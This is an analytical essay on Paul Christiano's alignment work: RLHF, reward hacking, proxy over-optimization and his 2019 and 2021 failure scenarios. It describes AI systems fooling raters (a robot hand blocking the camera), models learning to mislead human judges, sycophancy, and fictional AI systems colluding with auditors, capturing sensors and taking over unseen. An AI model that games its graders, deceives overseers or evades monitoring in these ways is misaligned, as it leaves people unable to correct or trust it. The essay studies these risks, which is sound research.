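# Paul Christiano on human feedback, measurable proxies and real interests

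## How training on human preferences works, and why Christiano helped build it

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, a decision he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

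Christiano is best known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to produce behaviour that people rate highly, usually through a learned model of their ratings. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as its inventor. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, calls him a "co-creator", which is more accurate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cite many earlier experiments with human ratings and rankings. They contributed a way to make the idea work with large neural networks, using a practical amount of human feedback.

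In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in some environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that turns behaviour into reward. In an arcade game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write the rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Agents often find unintended ways to score well on a proxy. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, lists it among five practical research problems.

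RLHF replaces the handwritten rule with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer. The training objective may still fail to reward what people want, which is a failure of outer alignment. Even if the objective is fine, the system may end up pursuing some other goal that also scored well in training, which is a failure of inner alignment. Christiano's own term, intent alignment, describes a system trying to do what its operators want.

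### From comparisons to a reward

The 2017 method uses two networks: a policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and the reward model. Three processes run side by side.

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
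3. The reward model adjusts to fit the comparisons collected so far.

Christiano and his co-authors asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. They counted a tie as half for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers.

To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a way to turn its numbers into a prediction about the rater. It gives each moment of a clip a predicted reward. Let R₁ be the sum of those rewards over clip 1 and R₂ the sum over clip 2. Then:

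P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted probability that the rater picks clip 1 is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picks clip 1 and about 1.31 if the rater picks clip 2, so the model is corrected more in the second case.

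Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 also give 0.73. The Elo system in chess similarly converts a gap in points into a chance of winning. Because only differences matter, the learned reward has no natural zero, and the method rescales it before the agent trains on it. The actual algorithm also assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every probability at 0.95.

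To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. Their tests showed that choosing questions this way hurt performance on some tasks.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the result. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before judging clips, taking three to five seconds for each.

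On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 labels that a program generated from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained directly on that reward, probably because the learned reward also gave credit to the steps that usually lead to success.

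Seven Atari games were harder. The researchers hid the on-screen score and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Most agents learned a good deal. On the driving game Enduro, the agent beat the algorithm it was compared with because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped it through a stage that random exploration rarely gets past. On Qbert, the agent never learned to clear the first level from human labels, perhaps because one- or two-second clips of the game are confusing to watch. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, and one author did the rating for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between the curves mean little.

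There is better evidence that the method needs little human feedback. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment; Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels amounted to roughly five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing cost about $25.

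The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant.

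One failure matters more for Christiano's later arguments than these successes. In one test, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, when the agent was still playing badly. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels were synthetic and matched the true reward exactly, so human error was not the cause. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and that part was not enough for the situations the agent reached later. Collecting comparisons throughout training corrects for this, because people keep seeing what the agent currently does.

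### The hand in front of the camera

New labels do not help when the rater cannot see the problem. OpenAI reported that a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, and raters approved because it looked like a grasp. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The formula shows why training rewards such a trick. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on screen, raters will call ties or split their votes evenly. Equal totals fit an even split best, because they give a probability of 0.5. The reward model therefore scores the two behaviours alike, and the agent has no incentive to learn the real grasp if the fake one is easier. Giving the reward model the exact position of the object would not change this, since none of the labels depend on it.

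People's approval, the rating they give based on what they can see and understand at the time, can differ from their real interests, which are what they would endorse if they understood what was happening and what would follow from it. The instructions for the 2017 experiments limited contractors to judging what they could see: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." That is sensible advice for a two-second clip of Pong, but it is less suitable for judging a business plan or a large piece of software.

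The grasping robot is one anecdote, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often such tricks appeared. A few white lines were enough to stop this one, but the fix depended on somebody knowing that the grasp was fake. Christiano's 2019 argument about measurable goals concerns cases where nobody knows that the result is fake.

### Why Christiano worked on it anyway

In November 2016, seven months before the paper, Christiano published an essay called "Prosaic AI alignment". Morgan S (2026), in a retrospective also titled *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls it a foundational text for empirical work on AI safety. In the essay, Christiano considers the possibility that engineers will build artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a person, mostly by extending existing methods, without "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". He gave this a chance of more than 10%.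 Such a system would probably come out of reinforcement learning, which can maximize something easy to calculate, like the profit of an automated company, but nobody knew how to make it carry out human wishes.

Christiano concluded that researchers should start at once with available methods, because most of what they did not yet know about future systems would not change the problem much. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the task was infeasible without a much deeper theory of intelligence. He replied that no argument for this view was close to rigorous, and that a convincing one would also be valuable, since the world would then have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe.

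RLHF was the simplest thing to try, and Christiano did not expect it to be enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he dates his doubts to 2015: the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage too fast for anyone to correct. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to took no interest in these deeper difficulties because they thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on at all. The robot tasks, which took 700 comparisons each, answered that objection.

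He also wanted a baseline. He argues that it is hard to persuade people to work on the ways RLHF might fail if nobody has built it or watched it fail, and a working system can show which of the theoretical worries are real. His last reason is that RLHF supports scalable oversight, methods that let people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Proposals such as Christiano's amplification and his OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving's debate need a system that can learn from expensive human judgements, and RLHF provides one. Christiano explicitly rejects the idea that every improvement to RLHF therefore contributes to safety.

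### Did it speed up commercial AI?

The post appeared in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, and much of the discussion under it is about ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated that this led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

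Christiano replied that ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well. He said ChatGPT became popular because it was built for conversation and easy to access when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He added that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that holding it back would have hidden what the models could do, so progress would have come later and more abruptly.

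Their estimates ended up closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT might have brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days.

The evidence on supervised training leans against Christiano, though none of it is conclusive. He saw only modest differences between an OpenAI model given supervised training on highly rated outputs and a successor trained with RLHF. Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which had apparently not been trained with RLHF, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. *What just happened?*, a later essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build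 a real chatbot." The essay also cites OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a small model with RLHF to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. It maintains that the larger model had already had supervised training. If it had not, the comparison would not bear on the dispute, because nobody denied that tuning helps.

The claim that others would have done it anyway is weak for a different reason. According to *What just happened?*, the most likely "others" were people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who also justified their work in terms of safety, and each could say that the rest would do it anyway. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, someone suggested that an inevitable invention must have had no net effect, and Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." That seems right, but it applies to the commercial effects as much as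 to the research benefits.

The value of the head start therefore depends largely on what researchers did with it. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He concedes that people could have waited and worked on other things in the meantime. His account explains why the same person built RLHF and warned about it, but it is less convincing as an argument that starting early was worthwhile.

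### How developers grade models now

Human raters are now one source of reward among several. Anthropic uses a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which a model gives part of the feedback that people used to give. Developers also use outcome-based training, where the reward depends on whether the model completes a task correctly, for instance whether a program it writes passes its tests. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), worries that enough of this training on long tasks with real effects would favour agents that seek resources and power.

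More graders do not necessarily mean better judgement. In *Aligned to whom?*, a blog post, the software engineer Lopopolo (2026) blames the clumsy, overcautious code that models write on non-experts who rewarded it in training. He argues that any automatic rater, AI judge or written rubric can introduce the same fault. He offers no training data to prove this, but the mechanism is the same as with the grasping robot, except that graders are misled by their lack of expertise rather than by the camera angle. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models.

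## The 2019 argument that optimization favours what can be measured

Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what he expected to happen if people built powerful AI without solving intent alignment. He thought failure would more likely come from ordinary machine learning and spread across ordinary institutions than follow the stereotype of a single malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Part I, "You get what you measure", describes the same kind of problem as the grasping robot, but on the scale of a society.

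### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to search for actions likely to win his vote. If the campaigner instead wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result will show whether the help has worked. The campaigner has to understand what helps Bob and why, even to learn from new data.

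Christiano gives several similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. His argument has four premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods. It works badly for goals that they cannot.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies. It does less for human reasoning about what people want in the long run.
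3. People use this power by giving AI systems proxies for their goals, and the proxies come apart from the goals as optimization gets stronger.
4. At first people notice this and repair the proxies. As the systems become more complex, the repairs get too hard for human reasoning and come to depend on trial and error too, which needs a measurable goal of its own.

He concludes that easily measured goals will eventually determine where society goes, whatever people intend.

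A police force that wants fewer complaints can start by preventing crime, but under enough pressure it does better by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. An auditor could catch this, but an AI auditor trained to produce reports that officials find reassuring would have the same fault, since its training would reward reassurance rather than accuracy.

Christiano does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Informed people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

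### Why machine learning might be different

The history of computing gives some reason to doubt this. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve a large class of optimization problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he chose a diet by common sense. People have generally tried new optimization methods widely, noticed where they gave silly answers, and stopped using them there.

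Dantzig could check the menu before following it, and anyone could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong. Christiano's argument is about results that look good to the people who have to approve them. It also assumes that AI runs much more of the world than the simplex algorithm did. Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) takes the scenario to require AI systems that are responsible for a very large part of the economy. The precedent is therefore weak evidence against the full scenario, but it does show that a bad proxy is fairly harmless as long as people can recognize and refuse bad results.

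In the comments on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organizations already chase what is easy to measure. He asked why AI should make this worse, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals as well. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means a few techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", but agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI. His claim that machine learning widens the gap therefore depends on how people train these systems, and could be false under a different training method.

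The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that AI could improve human reasoning too. He expected Part I to be "solved by default", since people with powerful AI would naturally use it to think better, an approach Christiano had been promoting. This seems to me the most important objection, but it depends on having methods to check whether AI is improving people's reasoning. Developers can easily train an assistant to make Bob feel better informed, but to train one that actually makes him better informed, they need some way to tell the difference, which is the measurement problem the argument started with.

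### How long the slow failure would last

Part II of the post describes a separate route to failure, through inner alignment. Training tries out many possible systems and keeps those that score well. Some of them might seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would behave usefully while people could still remove them, and stop doing so once a war, cyberattack or other shock left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

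The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the post made the outcome sound too gentle. A Vox article had taken Part I to mean that people become irrelevant rather than extinct, and Shulman thought readers were missing that AI systems would end up controlling the world's military force. Christiano partly defended the emphasis because he thought developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, for example by training them to act so that the resulting videos are ones people rate as acceptable. But the videos would still look fine after the real situation had gone wrong, and people couldn't comprehend the facts needed to understand the problem.

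Christiano then conceded the point about time: "In that sense Part I is misleading." He said it describes the last period in which people could have changed the outcome, which might seem very short to an onlooker. He suggested that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. He thought the worst sentence was the last one in Part I, which imagined human values as one weak force among many "by the time we spread through the stars".

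Shulman also doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, unless they had lost the power to do so, in which case they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano did not answer this or Shah's objection in the thread. He later came close to accepting half of Shulman's point, in a remark that another commenter quoted under the post: "I think misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in."

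Clarke suggests how the slow failure might become permanent without a sudden seizure of power. Companies and governments that refuse to use badly aimed AI may lose out to those that use it. Executives who profit from it may lobby against regulation, people may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and society may come to depend on the systems, which may also resist correction. One historical comparison is the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the other chiefs had them, and trading with the British made the Māori better off at first, but as a people they lost much of their control over their future. This example makes a slow loss of control believable, though we can't infer from it how long people would have to reverse the loss.

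### From institutions to human ratings

Christiano's post is about machine learning and institutions in general and does not discuss RLHF. Human ratings are easy to measure, since they arrive within seconds or minutes, but his argument applies to RLHF only if other conditions also hold. Raters must consistently miss something that matters to their real interests, because training would average out random mistakes. The AI system must also find behaviour that exploits what they miss, and that behaviour must score higher than doing the job properly. Finally, new labels and better-informed raters must fail to correct it.

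Optimization can go wrong because the reward model predicts the raters badly, or because the raters approve of something they don't want. Christiano mainly worries about the raters' errors, although most of the mathematics concerns the reward model's.

### The over-optimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained too hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

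The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

true reward = d(a − b log d)

"True reward" is the gold score, shifted so that the starting model averages zero. The quantity d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants a and b depend on the experiment, and the logarithm is natural.

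For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7, and returns to zero near d = 7.4. At d = 10 it is about −1.5, so the model is worse than it was before training. In general, the true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out.

The simplest kind of noise in the reward model would not produce the fall. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. Half of any gain in the score is then real, so true quality still rises. Noise with a different distribution could behave differently, but Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

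Some of their results are reassuring. Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimization, and a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion. Fresh labels should help too. If training restarts with a new reward model k times, and a and b stay the same, then under the formula the peak is k times as high and k times as far out. However, the researchers tested only two sizes of language model, and they warned that both were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

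The main limitation, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their "true" reward was itself a model, the gold model. Anything it wrongly scored highly counted as good, so the experiment could not detect raters approving of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues give the grasping robot as an example of this problem.

Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and still treats accurate scaling laws as a future goal.

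### When must a proxy fail?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes, and the proxy leaves out at least one. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the system can raise the proxy by giving up a little more of an omitted attribute as long as any is left.

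Their example is a recommender system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can go below zero. Setting all four to 5 reaches that limit and gives a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement, counted equally, sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

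Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. The set of states that the resources allow and that have at least a given value must be compact. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the total value stays above that level. The omitted attributes must also be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real lower limits may prevent the harm. If the recommender starts with all four attributes at 3, for a total of 12, optimizing the proxy raises the total to 14.1. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a floor, though proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

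Neth prefers a condition he calls Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present. A recommender that starts at 5 on everything meets this condition, because its starting total is 20 and the best possible total with well-being at zero is about 17.3, but one that starts at 3 does not. I find this condition more useful than compactness because it makes the danger depend on how much people have to lose.

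A proxy can fail even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it rewards an intermediate step one-twentieth as much as the final goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step.

These proofs don't show how soon a real system would go wrong. Neth considers the sensible precaution of stopping optimization when things start getting worse and looking for a better proxy. That works only if people can tell whether things are getting worse.

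### Do trained models fool their raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. To imitate a hurried reviewer, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

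The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
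|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests even when it was wrong. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

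Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, looked at the code and disagreed. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the text. Wen's team told the critics it had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers also lack time to read everything, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

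When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They found less severe cuts in the programming task but did not correct them and retest.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and the percentages in the table are not sound estimates for commercial systems. The judges still made real mistakes, even with the passage in front of them. The experiment also still shows that a model can learn to persuade when its grader cannot check the answer. Christiano worries about this situation, although here the researchers could remove the problem by giving the grader the text.

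### Flattery in products people use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI explained that the update had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted on his blog.

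According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), some testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly "off". The company released it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, which compare versions on groups of real users. The company gave more weight to those results than to a problem that people had noticed but could not easily measure.

OpenAI withdrew the update soon afterwards, which shows that users could still recognize the problem and the company could still fix it. The episode is good evidence that proxies diverge from goals, but it does not support the claim that people lose the ability to repair them. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", so we do not know how much the thumbs-up data contributed. As a remedy, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy.

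The flattery in the GPT-4o update was crude enough to spot easily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined how flattering advice affects people in a conflict with someone else. In two studies, the advice made participants significantly less willing to repair the conflict, even after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. An exploratory analysis suggested this was partly because the flattering models less often encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view. Yet sycophancy better matched users' immediate preferences, which gives developers a reason to keep it.

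Some conflicts are not worth repairing, and people's intentions are weaker evidence than their later actions. Still, a thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel shows only that the user liked it, and the other person in the quarrel cannot rate the answer.

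## Why better monitoring fails in Christiano's 2021 story

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because users could still see what was wrong with it. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in April 2021, is a fictional account of how people might lose that ability even if companies and governments deal sensibly with every problem they find.

### The kind of AI in the story

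The AI in the story works roughly like a design that Christiano described in 2018 and called the "unaligned benchmark". He meant a benchmark for safety researchers. If safe AI is much less capable than this design, people will be tempted to take their chances with the unsafe kind. The design has these steps:

1. A prediction model learns what the AI's sensors, such as cameras, will show after a given series of actions.
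2. People look at possible series of actions, together with the predicted observations, and score them. A reward model learns to predict the scores.
3. A search procedure, similar to the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero, explores many plans and picks the actions that should score highest.

In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips of things the agent had already done. In the 2021 story they score predictions, so they can reject a plan in advance if they foresee that it will lead to disaster. But as plans get more complicated, people stop understanding the individual actions and can only judge what the sensors are likely to show. The AI can then score well either by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, as the robot hand in front of the camera did in a crude way. Christiano thought controlling the sensors would usually be easier, because the world is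 subject to many more constraints than a picture of it.

Christiano considered two ways of writing a better score and thought neither would work. People could reward plans that keep them in control, but the sensors only show whether they appear to be in control. Or they could reward plans that lead to a good world, but then they would have to judge the whole world under conditions nobody has experienced. He also worried that if developers kept making it harder for an AI to tamper with its observations, they might eventually train one that could do so only by physically overpowering them.

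### From fraud to perfect reports

The story opens with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, invest money and help design weapons. People understand this work at first, but later they can't say why one robot design is better than another or whether an investment argument makes sense. They judge by results instead. Investors check their account balances, and the military checks whether American cities survive simulated wars.

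Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as reassuring messages keep coming out of it.

People fix these problems fairly easily by attaching a large penalty to any investment that later proves fraudulent, scoring the factory on corrected accounts, and watching the city by satellite. The AI systems then stop maximizing this month's figures and learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year.

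Suppose honest investing scores 8, while a fraud scores 20 but incurs a penalty of 100 if anyone discovers it. If the probability of discovery is p, the fraud's expected score is 20 − 100p, which beats honest investing only if p is below 12%. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to 1.2%. Heavier penalties and better detection rule out more frauds, but a fraud that nobody can discover still scores 20.

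People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred others would record an attack on any one. When drones threaten cities with theft and kidnapping, new rules make attacks easier to trace, and other AI systems make sure that harming people reduces every AI's reward. People don't understand how these rules work, but they can tell that nobody is dying.

By now machines build the sensors, maintain the communications and check the results. Watchdog systems still warn of danger, but a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors report no problem, while more sceptical ones always report one that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they can't trace.

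Finally, machines capture the sensors and the data centres, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No report shows anything wrong. After the earlier repairs, forecasts would have revealed any visible takeover in time for people to prevent it, so only a takeover that no sensor recorded could succeed.

### What the ending depends on

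The story depends on the AI systems continuing to pursue what they learned in training, which is to make things look good to people, including in hindsight. In the comments, Christiano called this one of the least realistic parts of the story. He chose it to isolate outer alignment.

Christiano also sketched two versions in which training produces a different goal. An AI might care only about the scores recorded for its own training, so it would need to seize the computers it runs on but not every camera in the world. Or it might behave well only to gain power, as in Part II of the 2019 post, and then it would only need to stop people from taking that power back. He expected things to go wrong earlier in both versions than in the main story. Both leave more options for a technical fix, but extra sensors help less.

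The story also depends on competition keeping people from shutting the factories down. For a long time they could still do so, but a country that did it alone would fall behind militarily. When a reader asked why governments would not use AI to negotiate and enforce a halt, Christiano replied that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

The last condition is that human thinking falls behind, even with excellent AI tutors. AI can improve a sensor only by a standard that people already know how to measure. To extend what they measure, people have to recognize a good new idea or a real threat for themselves, and in the story they do this far too slowly. This only partly answers Shah's 2019 objection that people would use AI to think better, because the story would end differently if AI sped up human judgement as much as it sped up industry.

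Christiano did not present the story as his forecast. Compared with what he expected, the story has harder alignment, a more competent society, a worse outcome and less trouble from inner alignment. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points, meaning he gave roughly a 10–20% chance to something at least that extreme. These figures can't simply be multiplied to get a probability for the whole story, because they aren't independent. For example, harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely.

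Christiano guessed that getting from a slightly strange world to one of runaway change would take between 3 and 30 years. The story is set near the fast end of that range, and he thought it would be much less frightening if people had longer to work on the problem.

### Why doesn't an inspector report the plot?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, asked why the AI systems fight humans but not each other. Christiano replied that they do fight each other, though mostly in ordinary ways, as when the marketing systems of two burger chains compete for customers. But many of them would score well in a world where people are deluded, so they tend to bring that world about even without agreeing to.

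The discussion then turned to why no AI inspector exposes the plan to capture the cameras, since doing so should earn it an enormous reward. Christiano answered that if people could understand the evidence, they would not need a conflict between machines, because they would already have trained some systems to explain risks to them. The plan must therefore be one that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch.

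The story depends on every warning that people could understand and verify failing, because a single one might be enough to change the outcome. Christiano admitted that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own view. He thought events would eventually become this hard to understand, but that there would probably be enough time before then for AI to help solve alignment.

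In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano gave another reason why inspectors might stay silent. He compared a takeover to a coup. While people are in control, an AI that rebels will lose, since other systems will report or stop it. But if enough systems expect a takeover to succeed, each has reason to join. A war or other shock could shift them from the first situation to the second. Because the systems share a training method, they are also more likely to share the same fault.

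Some researchers now look for small-scale versions of this behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations with models from six developers to study several kinds of misbehaviour, including protecting another model against a user's instructions. These are case studies of constructed situations, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model acting as a real inspector would fail to report another model.

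### Using AI to improve alignment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for instance through debate, in which AI systems criticize each other's proposals. Christiano replied that the researchers had trained their systems with such methods, or better ones, and that it was not clear this changed the main dynamic.

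Dai wanted the story to explain what went wrong when people tried methods such as debate, but it doesn't. Christiano wrote only that alignment might turn out to be intractable. He assumed that such methods would fall short, so the story isn't evidence against debate.

Dai also worried about persuasion. Christiano expected people's own AI systems to screen their messages, because recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Dai replied that an attacker could imitate an ordinary conversation about philosophy and lead someone to a conclusion that neither they nor their AI could tell was false. Christiano thought this was largely a separate problem, because he hoped people could put off the hardest moral questions until they were safe. Waiting seems reasonable for abstract ethics, but people would still have to judge arguments about whether they were safe.

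### Are the machines at fault, or the competition between them?

Christiano published his story partly because the AI researcher Andrew Critch had just posted a similar one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's "Production Web", companies adopt AI management software because those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and grow too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods at first but eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

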